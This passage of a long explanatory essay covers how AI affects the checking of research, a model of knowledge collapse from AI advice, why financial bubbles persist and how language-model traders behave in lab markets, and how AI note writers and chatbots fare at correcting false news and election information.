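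AI has also become much better at rerunning published analyses. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench*, a test in which AI agents must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Kapoor reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95% after the researchers corrected grading errors.

But checking a paper involves more than getting the same numbers. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues (2025), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce social science findings. Teams without AI reproduced about as many results as teams that used it, and found more of the major errors. Teams told to let the AI lead did far worse than either. The teams with AI used older models than the one in Kapoor's test, so the gap has probably narrowed.

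An AI agent that reran Blondlot's calculations would probably have approved them, because the mistake was in what he thought he saw. To expose it, Wood had to go into the laboratory and remove the prism. AI can make checking existing evidence much easier, but correcting this kind of error takes a new observation.

When papers are easier to write, checkers also have more to read. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, began to limit each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement of the cap, explains that monthly submissions had about doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. The total rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author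 cap*. More papers could mean more evidence, but they also make a decisive result easier to miss, and the cap also restricts people who have three good papers to submit in a month.

### When good advice reduces shared knowledge

Wood went to France because he had tried to find N-rays himself and failed. Many corrections begin when someone tries something out and notices that it doesn't work. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which accurate AI advice leads people to try things out less, until their shared knowledge declines.

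The model divides knowledge into general knowledge, which is useful to everyone (such as how a disease works), and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case (such as a patient's symptoms). A good decision needs both, and in the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

People have to work to learn about their own case, and that work also adds a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes an unusual bug and posts the solution online. People gain almost nothing from this contribution, so they decide how hard to work based only on their own case. When AI gives them advice about that case, they have less reason to work, so they add less to general knowledge.

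General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the average squared error) of the community's best estimate. If X is the precision now, C is what everyone's effort adds and D is how much the world changes, next period's precision X′ is given by:

1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + D

Suppose D is 0.1, X is 5 and people contribute 5. Then 1/X′ is 1/10 + 0.1, or 0.2, so X′ is 5 again and knowledge holds steady. If good AI advice reduces contributions to 2 and they stay there, X gradually falls to about 3.6. In the model, however, contributions fall further, because less general knowledge makes learning about one's own case less useful and people make even less effort.

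Whether this decline can reach zero depends on whether the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%, is above or below 4. If general knowledge is already very low and then falls to a quarter of its former level, the contributions needed to maintain it fall to about a sixteenth, and the reward for effort falls to about half. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a quarter, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to one sixty-fourth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

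When the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge settles at a positive level, although more accurate AI lowers that level. When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is below a certain accuracy, a community keeps its general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point and loses all of it if it starts below. If the AI is more accurate than that, every community ends with no general knowledge, however much it had at first, and even excellent advice about individual cases is then useless.

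Long-run welfare, meaning how well people's decisions turn out minus the effort they put in, first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls. The proof needs one technical assumption about how much people know about their own case beforehand. Welfare rises at first because moderately accurate advice improves decisions while reducing shared knowledge only a little. It falls later because very accurate advice adds little more to each decision but greatly reduces the effort that everyone else depends on.

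The best accuracy is therefore somewhere in the middle, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could hold AI there by adding noise to its advice. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first suspend the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. The margin for error could be small. In the model, the best accuracy for very large communities is 1/α of the level that causes collapse, where α measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. This kind of collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be more than 80% of the level that causes collapse, and a regulator who set accuracy a quarter too high would cause it.

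In the model, by contrast, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of such sharing.

### Replies to the model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the danger is real but dispute how likely it is. Their main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the result depends. They expect this elasticity to vary between fields. Doctors have licences and reputations to protect and can be sued, which gives them reasons to keep learning that someone fixing a home printer lacks.

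They also object that AI can itself add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. The original paper partly anticipates this. If AI supplies a steady flow of new general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate personal advice still lowers it. The level depends on how much the AI discovers, which could be a great deal in fields where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics. AI would help less where researchers have to follow patients for a year, as with ulcers.

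Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the model learns for private gain. Real communities also include experienced people who teach, check and preserve knowledge because others depend on them, as grandmothers do in many societies. AI advice wouldn't reduce their effort in the same way. Even a few such people would remove the trap at zero, for the same reason AI discoveries do. They might not keep knowledge high, though, and the model doesn't include an estimate of how many a community would need.

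By contrast, Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that the model is too optimistic. In Fetzer's account, firms profit from predicting what individuals will do, so markets reward personal advice and neglect the checking and replication that maintain general knowledge. Fetzer does not estimate how large this effect is.

The assumption that advice about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge is also questionable. A patient who takes the right antibiotic gets better without knowing anything about bacteria. If AI systems kept the general knowledge and applied it correctly, people could keep making good decisions after forgetting it, but they would find it hard to notice when the AI was wrong.

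The best evidence that any of this is happening comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have continued to do so in private chats. Either way, other people can no longer read the answers, but only the first would show that effort had fallen. To tell the two apart, researchers would need data from the private channels, which Kallel and El Louadi suggest getting through partnership agreements. They also suggest tracking several public sites at once, though that would only show whether discussion had moved between public sites.

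## Losses, prices and the end of financial bubbles

Robert Wood had no financial stake in N-rays, but an investor who sees that a share is overpriced can profit from the mistake. Financial markets should therefore attract sceptics, whose trades should bring the price down. In several famous bubbles, however, well-informed investors kept buying even though they doubted the price.

A share's fundamental value is what all its future payments are worth today. A share that will pay £10 a year for two years and then nothing is worth slightly less than £20, because people prefer money now to money later. In a bubble, the price stays well above fundamental value. An investor who owns the share can sell it, and one who doesn't can sell it short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying another later to return to the lender. If the price drops from £100 to £20 in the meantime, the short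 seller makes £80, less the cost of borrowing.

### Why sceptics may keep buying

Short sellers can be right that a share is overpriced and still lose everything. An index of internet share prices in *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) rose from 200 in November 1998 to 1,030 at the start of March 2000, then fell to 430 by the end of April. Someone who sold short at 200 would, at the peak, have owed more than five times what they had received, and would still have been losing money after the 58% fall.

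The shares were also hard to borrow. A short seller leaves the proceeds of the sale with the lender as a deposit and earns interest on it, but lenders pay less interest when many people want to borrow the same share. In February 2000 they paid an average of 4.3% on internet shares and 5.4% on others. Lenders could also ask for the shares back early, which would force the short seller to buy at that day's price.

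These costs explain why sceptics might stay out of a bubble, but not why they would join it. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) use a model to explain why they would. Over-optimistic investors drive up a share price and expect it to rise at the same rate for ever. The price passes fundamental value at a moment nobody can observe. Informed traders then notice one after another, without knowing whether they have noticed early or late. None of them is rich enough to bring the price down alone, but the price collapses once a certain proportion of them have sold.

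Suppose 100 informed traders notice a bubble, ten in each of the first ten weeks, and it bursts when 30 of them have sold. If they all wait twelve weeks after noticing, the first ten sell in week 13 and the price collapses in week 15. By then every informed trader has known about the bubble for at least five weeks. At most 30 of them sell before the collapse, but since nobody knows how many others noticed first, they can all hope to be among the 30.

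Waiting to sell makes sense as long as a crash is unlikely enough. If the price is rising by 3% a month and a crash would wipe out 30%, a trader gains on average by staying in for another month if the chance of a crash that month is below 3/33, or about 9%. Once the bubble has grown so much that a crash would wipe out 60%, the limit falls to 3/63, or a little under 5%. Each trader eventually sells, but the bubble can grow for a long time before that happens.

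A public event can end the bubble sooner by giving everyone the same moment to sell, even if they learn nothing new about the shares. A sharp fall in the price can do this by itself. In a cascade, people have little evidence, and news works by adding to it. The traders in this model have plenty of evidence but don't know when the others will act on it. They also make money for as long as the error lasts, unlike Kuran's silent doubters, who stay quiet to avoid trouble.

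### Hoare's Bank and the hedge funds

Hoare's Bank, a young private bank in the West End of London, kept detailed records through 1720, the year that shares in the South Sea Company soared and collapsed. *Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006) reports that South Sea stock made up 14% of the bank's assets on 24 June. But the bank's accounts valued the shares at about £250 each, roughly what it had paid. At the market price of £765, they would have made up about a third of its assets.

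The partners sold while prices were still high. In November 1721 they took more than £27,000 of trading profits out of the bank, where their entire stake had been £39,608 the year before. In an earlier article, *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004), Temin and Voth use the bank's daily trades to argue that it knew the shares were overpriced. Restrictions on short selling did not stop it from betting on a fall, but it found buying more profitable. One well-timed sale could have been luck, and the bank's records are available partly because it survived when many of its rivals did not.

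Other shrewd investors had worse timing. Thomas Guy, the bookseller who founded Guy's Hospital, seems to have thought the shares were overpriced from the start. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), he sold his at an average of £420, about half the later peak. He also sold call options, which gave other people the right to buy shares from him at a fixed price. The market price kept rising, so he had to buy shares for more than his customers paid him. If the options had expired a month later, he would have made a large profit. In a well-known account that Abreu and Brunnermeier repeat, Isaac Newton sold at a profit of £3,500, bought back in and lost £20,000.

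Braggion's *Credit Provision and Stock Trading* uses every share transaction in three major British companies during 1720 to show that investors who traded on borrowed money tended to buy after prices rose and sell after they fell. As a group, they made large trading losses.

Similarly, hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the dot-com boom. These lightly regulated investment funds can use short sales to bet on falling prices, so economists would expect them to bet against a bubble if anyone did. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) collected the share holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the US authorities every quarter. When technology shares peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the most expensive technology shares, which made up only 21% of the market. The funds' returns show that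 short sales elsewhere did not cancel out these holdings.

The managers seem to have been aware of the bubble, since they tended to reduce their holdings of a company before its share price peaked and move into others that were still rising. The technology shares they held beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter. Twelve quarters of data are too few to rule out luck, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found no such success in the funds' other shares, which suggests that the managers understood something specific about technology shares. They owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so their buying can't explain the boom, but it shows that people with the knowledge and the means to bet against the bubble mostly preferred to profit from it.

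Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, a large fund manager, sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. Prices kept rising and clients left, withdrawing about a quarter of one Tiger fund's assets in the last three months of the year. In March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall, Robertson announced that the fund would close. George Soros's firm, by contrast, raised the proportion of its portfolio in technology from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter of 1999, and lost heavily in the crash. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," explained Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed its main fund. He resigned, but the firm stayed in business.

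A manager who invests other people's money therefore has to be proved right before the clients lose patience. Tiger's clients had less information than Robertson and judged the fund by its recent results, which were poor because other investors were still making the mistake he had avoided.

### How the dot-com boom ended

Ofek and Richardson link the end of the boom to a large group of shareholders who had just become free to sell. When a company first sells shares to the public, its founders, employees and early backers usually agree to a lock-up, a period of some months in which they cannot sell their own shares. These people knew the companies well and many were probably less optimistic than the public, but they could not bring the price down by selling until the lock-up ended. Hundreds of internet companies had listed within a short time, so many lock-ups ended close together. By the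 summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of shares had come out of lock-up.

The effect is visible in individual companies, whose shares fell by an average of 2% relative to other internet shares in the two days up to the end of a lock-up. Trading volume roughly doubled. The shares kept underperforming for months as insiders gradually sold. Short selling also increased, perhaps because more shares were available to borrow.

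It is less certain that the end of lock-ups brought down the whole market. Share sales increased at about the time of the crash, but there was only one crash, and other events that spring may have contributed. Some insiders probably sold to diversify, whatever they thought of the price. Investors also knew in advance when each lock-up would end, so if they had been free to bet on a fall, they should have pushed the price down beforehand. The fact that prices did not fall sooner is further evidence that sceptics could not easily trade on what they knew.

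Ofek and Richardson think individual investors were responsible for much of the optimism. They found that institutions such as pension funds owned 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of other companies. But Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu found that institutions bought more of the new technology shares than individuals did from 1997 until March 2000. Both findings could be true, since institutions can buy quickly and still own less than usual, and technology is a wider category than the internet. Still, the second finding makes it harder to blame the boom on individuals.

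In March 2000, many kinds of institutions began selling at the same time, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model would predict, while individuals bought even faster than before. Prices had started to correct, but many individuals still believed in the boom. They bought from the institutions as prices fell and took losses that the institutions avoided.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

People can argue about whether a price in a real market is a bubble because nobody knows the fundamental value for certain. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) created an asset whose value every trader could work out. It paid a random dividend, averaging 24 cents, at the end of each of 15 trading periods and then became worthless. All the traders knew the odds.

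At the start, the asset was worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60. Before the tenth dividend, six payments remained and it was worth $1.44. Before the last, it was worth 24 cents. Someone who paid $3 before the tenth dividend could profit only if the remaining dividends were very high or another buyer paid even more.

In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price rose well above this value and then crashed, usually towards the end. The gap between price and value can be larger than the value itself. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 markets with human traders and a different asset, which was worth 14 units throughout. The average price was typically about 21 units away from that value.

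Uncertainty about the dividends does not seem to be the main cause of the bubbles. Experimenters later told traders exactly what each dividend would be, and inexperienced traders still produced bubbles. They were probably betting on what other traders would pay. In the 1988 experiments, the price tended to rise after periods with more bids than offers, which fits this explanation.

Williams and colleagues had already noticed that experienced traders produced fewer bubbles. After years of repeated experiments, Porter and Smith concluded in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that prices settled near fundamental value only when a group had been through the market together. But real markets always have newcomers. In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005) had groups of six trade through the same market three times, then replaced two or four of the six with beginners.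 Bubbles stayed small or did not appear, even when only two experienced traders remained. This is one of the more hopeful results in the field because it suggests that a minority of traders who remember the last crash can protect everyone else.

But the protection is limited to conditions that traders already know. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) gave much more cash and more uncertain dividends to groups that had learned to trade near fundamental value, and the bubbles came back. Other groups traded under these new conditions from the start and still showed some tendency to bubble in their third market. Railways and the internet each brought similar conditions, with plenty of money to invest and profits that were hard to predict, so investors who had learned from one boom may not have been ready for the next.

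### Naming a bubble before it bursts

The economist Eugene Fama objects that people only call something a bubble after the price has fallen. If nobody can tell beforehand which rising prices will crash, the sceptics who were right may just have been lucky, and people have forgotten the ones who were wrong.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's share prices at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases, the industry crashed within the next two years, meaning that its share prices fell by 40% or more from some point in that period. Fama is right that returns after these rises were not unusually low on average, and anyone who called every such rise a bubble would have been wrong almost half the time.

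But the chance of a crash rises with the size of the boom. It was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points and about 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. Other warning signs, such as volatile prices and companies issuing many new shares, helped distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't. A sceptic can therefore estimate the risk of a crash but not its timing, which Robertson needed to know.

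A crash also doesn't prove that the earlier price was a mistake, because unforeseeable bad news may have caused the fall. As with the railway booms, the test is whether evidence available at the time could justify the price. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that internet share prices at the peak made sense only if the average company's profits grew faster than those of some of the fastest-growing companies in the past and investors accepted earning nothing for decades. Anyone could have made that calculation in early 2000, so the dot-com boom fits the definition of a mass belief error better than tulip mania does.

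Nobody can yet apply this test with confidence to the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reports that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The first two worries could mean that investors had been too optimistic, while the third was a response to news. An early fall can also mislead, as it did with British railway shares in the 1830s.

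### AI traders

If AI systems trade in place of people, they might avoid the mistakes that people make in laboratory markets. Henning and colleagues tested this with six large language models that are now several generations old. The models traded an asset that paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. Cash earned 5% per period, so 14 units of cash also earned 0.7, which made the asset worth 14. After 30 periods the experimenters bought it back at that price.

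In most of the markets, all 20 traders were copies of one model, each told to maximise its own profit. The traders could write themselves notes to read in later rounds. In three further markets, four copies of each model traded together. The table shows the typical gap between the price and the true value, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | Typical distance from the value of 14 | What prices did |
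|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near the value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near the value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Started well below the value, then rose |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below the value |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Bubble in one market out of three |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

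Even the worst model kept prices much closer to the value than people did. But the test was easy for a language model, because the value takes one line of arithmetic to calculate and the models had probably read about this classic experiment in training. Investors in 1999, by contrast, had to guess the future profits of companies that had never made any. The experiment shows that some models will stick to a value they can calculate while others still chase a rising price, but it provides little evidence of how they would behave when the value is a matter of opinion. The bubble in one of the mixed markets also shows that the more careful models could not always restrain the others.

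In a 2025 study of herding, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee gave language models a task that earlier researchers had set financial professionals. Each trader has a private signal about an asset and sees what others have done. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the AI agents followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for at most 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

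These agents were much more independent than the ones that recommended songs in the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. This may be because a trader with a signal of known reliability can calculate what to do, while choosing a song is a matter of taste. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told the agents to maximise profit, they began to join cascades when doing so was profitable. A bank would presumably want its trading agents to maximise profit, so a model's behaviour without that instruction may be a poor guide to how it would trade for the bank.

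The experiment also gave every agent a separate signal. In a real market, agents built on the same model may read the same news and interpret it the same way. Each could then follow its own judgement and still make the same trade as the others.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reviews reports that the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements published between 2023 and 2025. All three expect AI to make finance more efficient, but they are concerned that many firms will depend on the same few suppliers, that firms' models will behave alike, and that a mistaken decision will spread faster than people can stop it. They base these concerns on how firms buy and use AI, not on measured losses from shared models.

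In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, bubbles last because informed traders notice overpricing at different times. Shared AI could therefore make bubbles either shorter or worse. If copies of one AI all recognised an overpriced share on the same morning, each would want to sell before the others, and the bubble would end almost at once. But if the AI missed the overpricing, none of the copies would bet against the share, and a single alarming report might later make them all sell together. Nobody has yet measured either effect in a real market.

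*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that making firms use different models would not be enough to stop AI agents from moving together, because agents can react to one another even if they have no model or signal in common. The paper also points out that herding can be sensible for each trader and still increase the risk of large losses for the whole system. It concludes that agents need to operate in independent environments, which is difficult in a market because everyone watches the same prices.

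Regulators could at least look for the problem before it causes a crash. They could put several firms' trading agents into one simulated market, with the instructions the firms actually use, and give them all the same plausible but false report about a company. Regulators would learn more about the risk from how many agents sold, and how long the others took to buy the shares back, than from a list of which firm uses which supplier.

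## Journalists, fact-checkers and AI answers

Journalists have to tell everyone about a false belief they spot, while a trader can profit from one by keeping quiet. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June 2026 and that outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. To correct a claim like this, somebody first has to find out who fired and publish the evidence. People who heard the false claim then have to see the correction, believe it and remember it.

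A correction loses people at every step. Suppose a fact-check reaches 20% of the people who heard a claim and convinces half of them, and half of those it convinced still remember it a month later. By then, only 5% of the original audience is better informed, even though the fact-check worked quite well on the people who read it.

### What readers believe and remember

Fact-checks usually change what their readers believe. In experiments published in 2021, the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading one raised people's accuracy by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In 2022, John Carey and colleagues found shorter-lived effects from fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada. False beliefs declined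 at first but returned by later rounds of the survey, even among people who had seen fact-checks repeatedly. Participants may have kept hearing the false claims in the meantime.

People can also accept a correction and still reason from the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many who remembered the correction still blamed the paint when asked about the smoke. They did this less when they had another explanation, such as evidence of arson. "Russia shelled the monastery" will therefore probably work better as a correction than "Ukraine did not shell the monastery".

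A chatbot could make it less important to remember a fact-check, because people can ask again. But those who have forgotten that a claim is false may see no reason to ask.

### How Community Notes chooses its corrections

Most fact-checks appear on a different website from the claim they correct. Community Notes, which began in January 2021 on what is now X, attaches corrections to the posts themselves. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

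To work this out, an algorithm fits a simple equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = a + r + h + (v × s)

Here a is the average rating across the site, r is how generous this rater usually is, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The remainder, h, is the note's helpfulness score, which has to pass a threshold. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the algorithm learns the viewpoints from past ratings alone, but that they closely match left-right politics.

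Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, so it gets 82 votes. The second appeals to 70% of each side, so it gets 70. The first would win a simple vote. But the algorithm attributes much of the first note's support to slant, which leaves it with roughly the average of the two sides, or 50%, compared with 70% for the second.

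Opponents may share an error, so their agreement does not prove that a note is accurate, and an accurate note will stay hidden if one side dislikes it. The record on accuracy is good, at least in medicine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. But most proposed notes never appear. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings, and only about a tenth of the human-written notes that attract enough attention are shown.

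A note slows the spread of the post it is attached to. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that notes cut further growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Miller and colleagues give the study's overall figure as 46%. These cuts apply only to reposts made after the note appears. If a post already has 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a 46% cut in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total.

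Notes tend to arrive late. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that on average they may miss the most viral stage of a post's spread. The researchers calculate that total reposts would have been 53% lower if every note had appeared two hours after the post. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a later analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right, because notes can slow the spread of the posts they are attached to but have little effect across the site if most false posts never get one.

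### AI writers join the volunteers

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes, while people still rated them. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that by June 2026 the company's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes that X showed publicly. The AI writer proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where other writers also proposed notes. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the change.

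The AI notes may have replaced some human ones, although Miller and colleagues describe them as an addition. For every 100 notes that X showed before the change, it showed 186 a year later. If the AI writer's share was still 52%, everyone else wrote about 89 of those, so the number of human notes shown may have fallen slightly. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues infer that nobody felt the need to write an alternative, but volunteers may also have stopped trying because the AI was usually quicker.

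Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI's notes on average. The AI's advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and shrank towards the political extremes. The advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

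X still showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers couldn't see a post until enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes were posted earlier and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. Volunteers decide whether a note is helpful, and they may not have checked its sources.

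### Tests of AI answers

People who ask a chatbot about a rumour may get a correction without seeing a note or a fact-check. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in Britain use chatbots for news every week. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a far higher figure from the regulator Ofcom. The two surveys probably asked about different things, but by either figure the quality of chatbots' answers affects millions of people.

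In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots that could search the web. They used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

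AI summaries in search engines did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This test is generous to the search pages, since someone could click on a bad link and miss the good one. Even so, chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the search pages did, while the AI summaries did so more often.

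A warning can also come too late in an answer to do much good. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It replied that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported this, although the report was a fake. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

A larger test the year before, run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, had shown more problems. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). In a comparison limited to the BBC, the share of answers with significant problems had dropped to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC test. There seems to have been no full repeat, and the EBU was still citing the 2025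 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures describe models that are now well out of date. The graders also worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences, although that doesn't make their findings wrong.

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products common voter questions. On questions about how to vote, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in one case Claude gave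 registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Two further tests widen the range of results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news.

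| Test | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, chatbots only | Did not clearly debunk a false story | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeated a false claim | Over 28% |
| EBU, 2025 | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| EBU, 2025 | Major problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI's study | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
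| Gardner | Wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Gardner | Error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |

### Why the results differ

Much of the spread in results comes from what each test counts as a failure. Longer answers also contain more facts to get wrong. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, there is a one in three chance that at least one is wrong. Forum AI would count an answer with one error as wrong, but someone who only wanted to know whether Ukraine had shelled a monastery might never notice the mistake.

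Refusals can lower or raise a chatbot's measured failure rate, depending on how an audit counts them. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes an August 2025 NewsGuard audit in which the share of false answers had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the share of false answers rose much less, from about 26% to 35%. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) instead counts refusals as failures. By that measure, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China falsehoods and Western ones 24%, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often would not answer.

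A chatbot can look accurate by leaving information out. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for ballot guides for addresses in every American county. The congressional district was missing from 48% of the guides. Of the guides that named one, 22% got it wrong, or about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes because they usually didn't name a district.

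The accuracy of AI answers also depends on how much good information is available when someone asks. NewsGuard (2025) audited chatbots in June 2025, during several breaking news events, and found that they failed 40% of the time. It points out that false claims had spread before reliable reporting was available. The political scientist Morgan Wack and colleagues likewise found more errors where reliable sources were scarce and dubious ones plentiful, according to NPR's description of their working paper. Governments can exploit such gaps by planting false stories for chatbots to find.

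Over five months, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it had published articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors, most of them before publication. Full Fact lists six mistakes from after publication, five of them about pictures or videos. For example, Grok still labelled a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated.

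The articles may have helped, but other outlets could have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Pictures are probably harder because a chatbot has to recognise an image before it can find an article about it. Some of the errors also came from older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same chatbot can answer differently depending on how people reach it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive in the voting test because the researchers partly used its developer interface. The researchers replied that they had compared this with the website and found similar answers, Bot Mutiny reports. The researchers also asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, and 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. Google objected to the NPR test, saying such questions are rare. Their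 rarity is a reason not to treat the results as an average for all questions, but someone who had just heard a false story might ask them.

### Fewer visits to the sources

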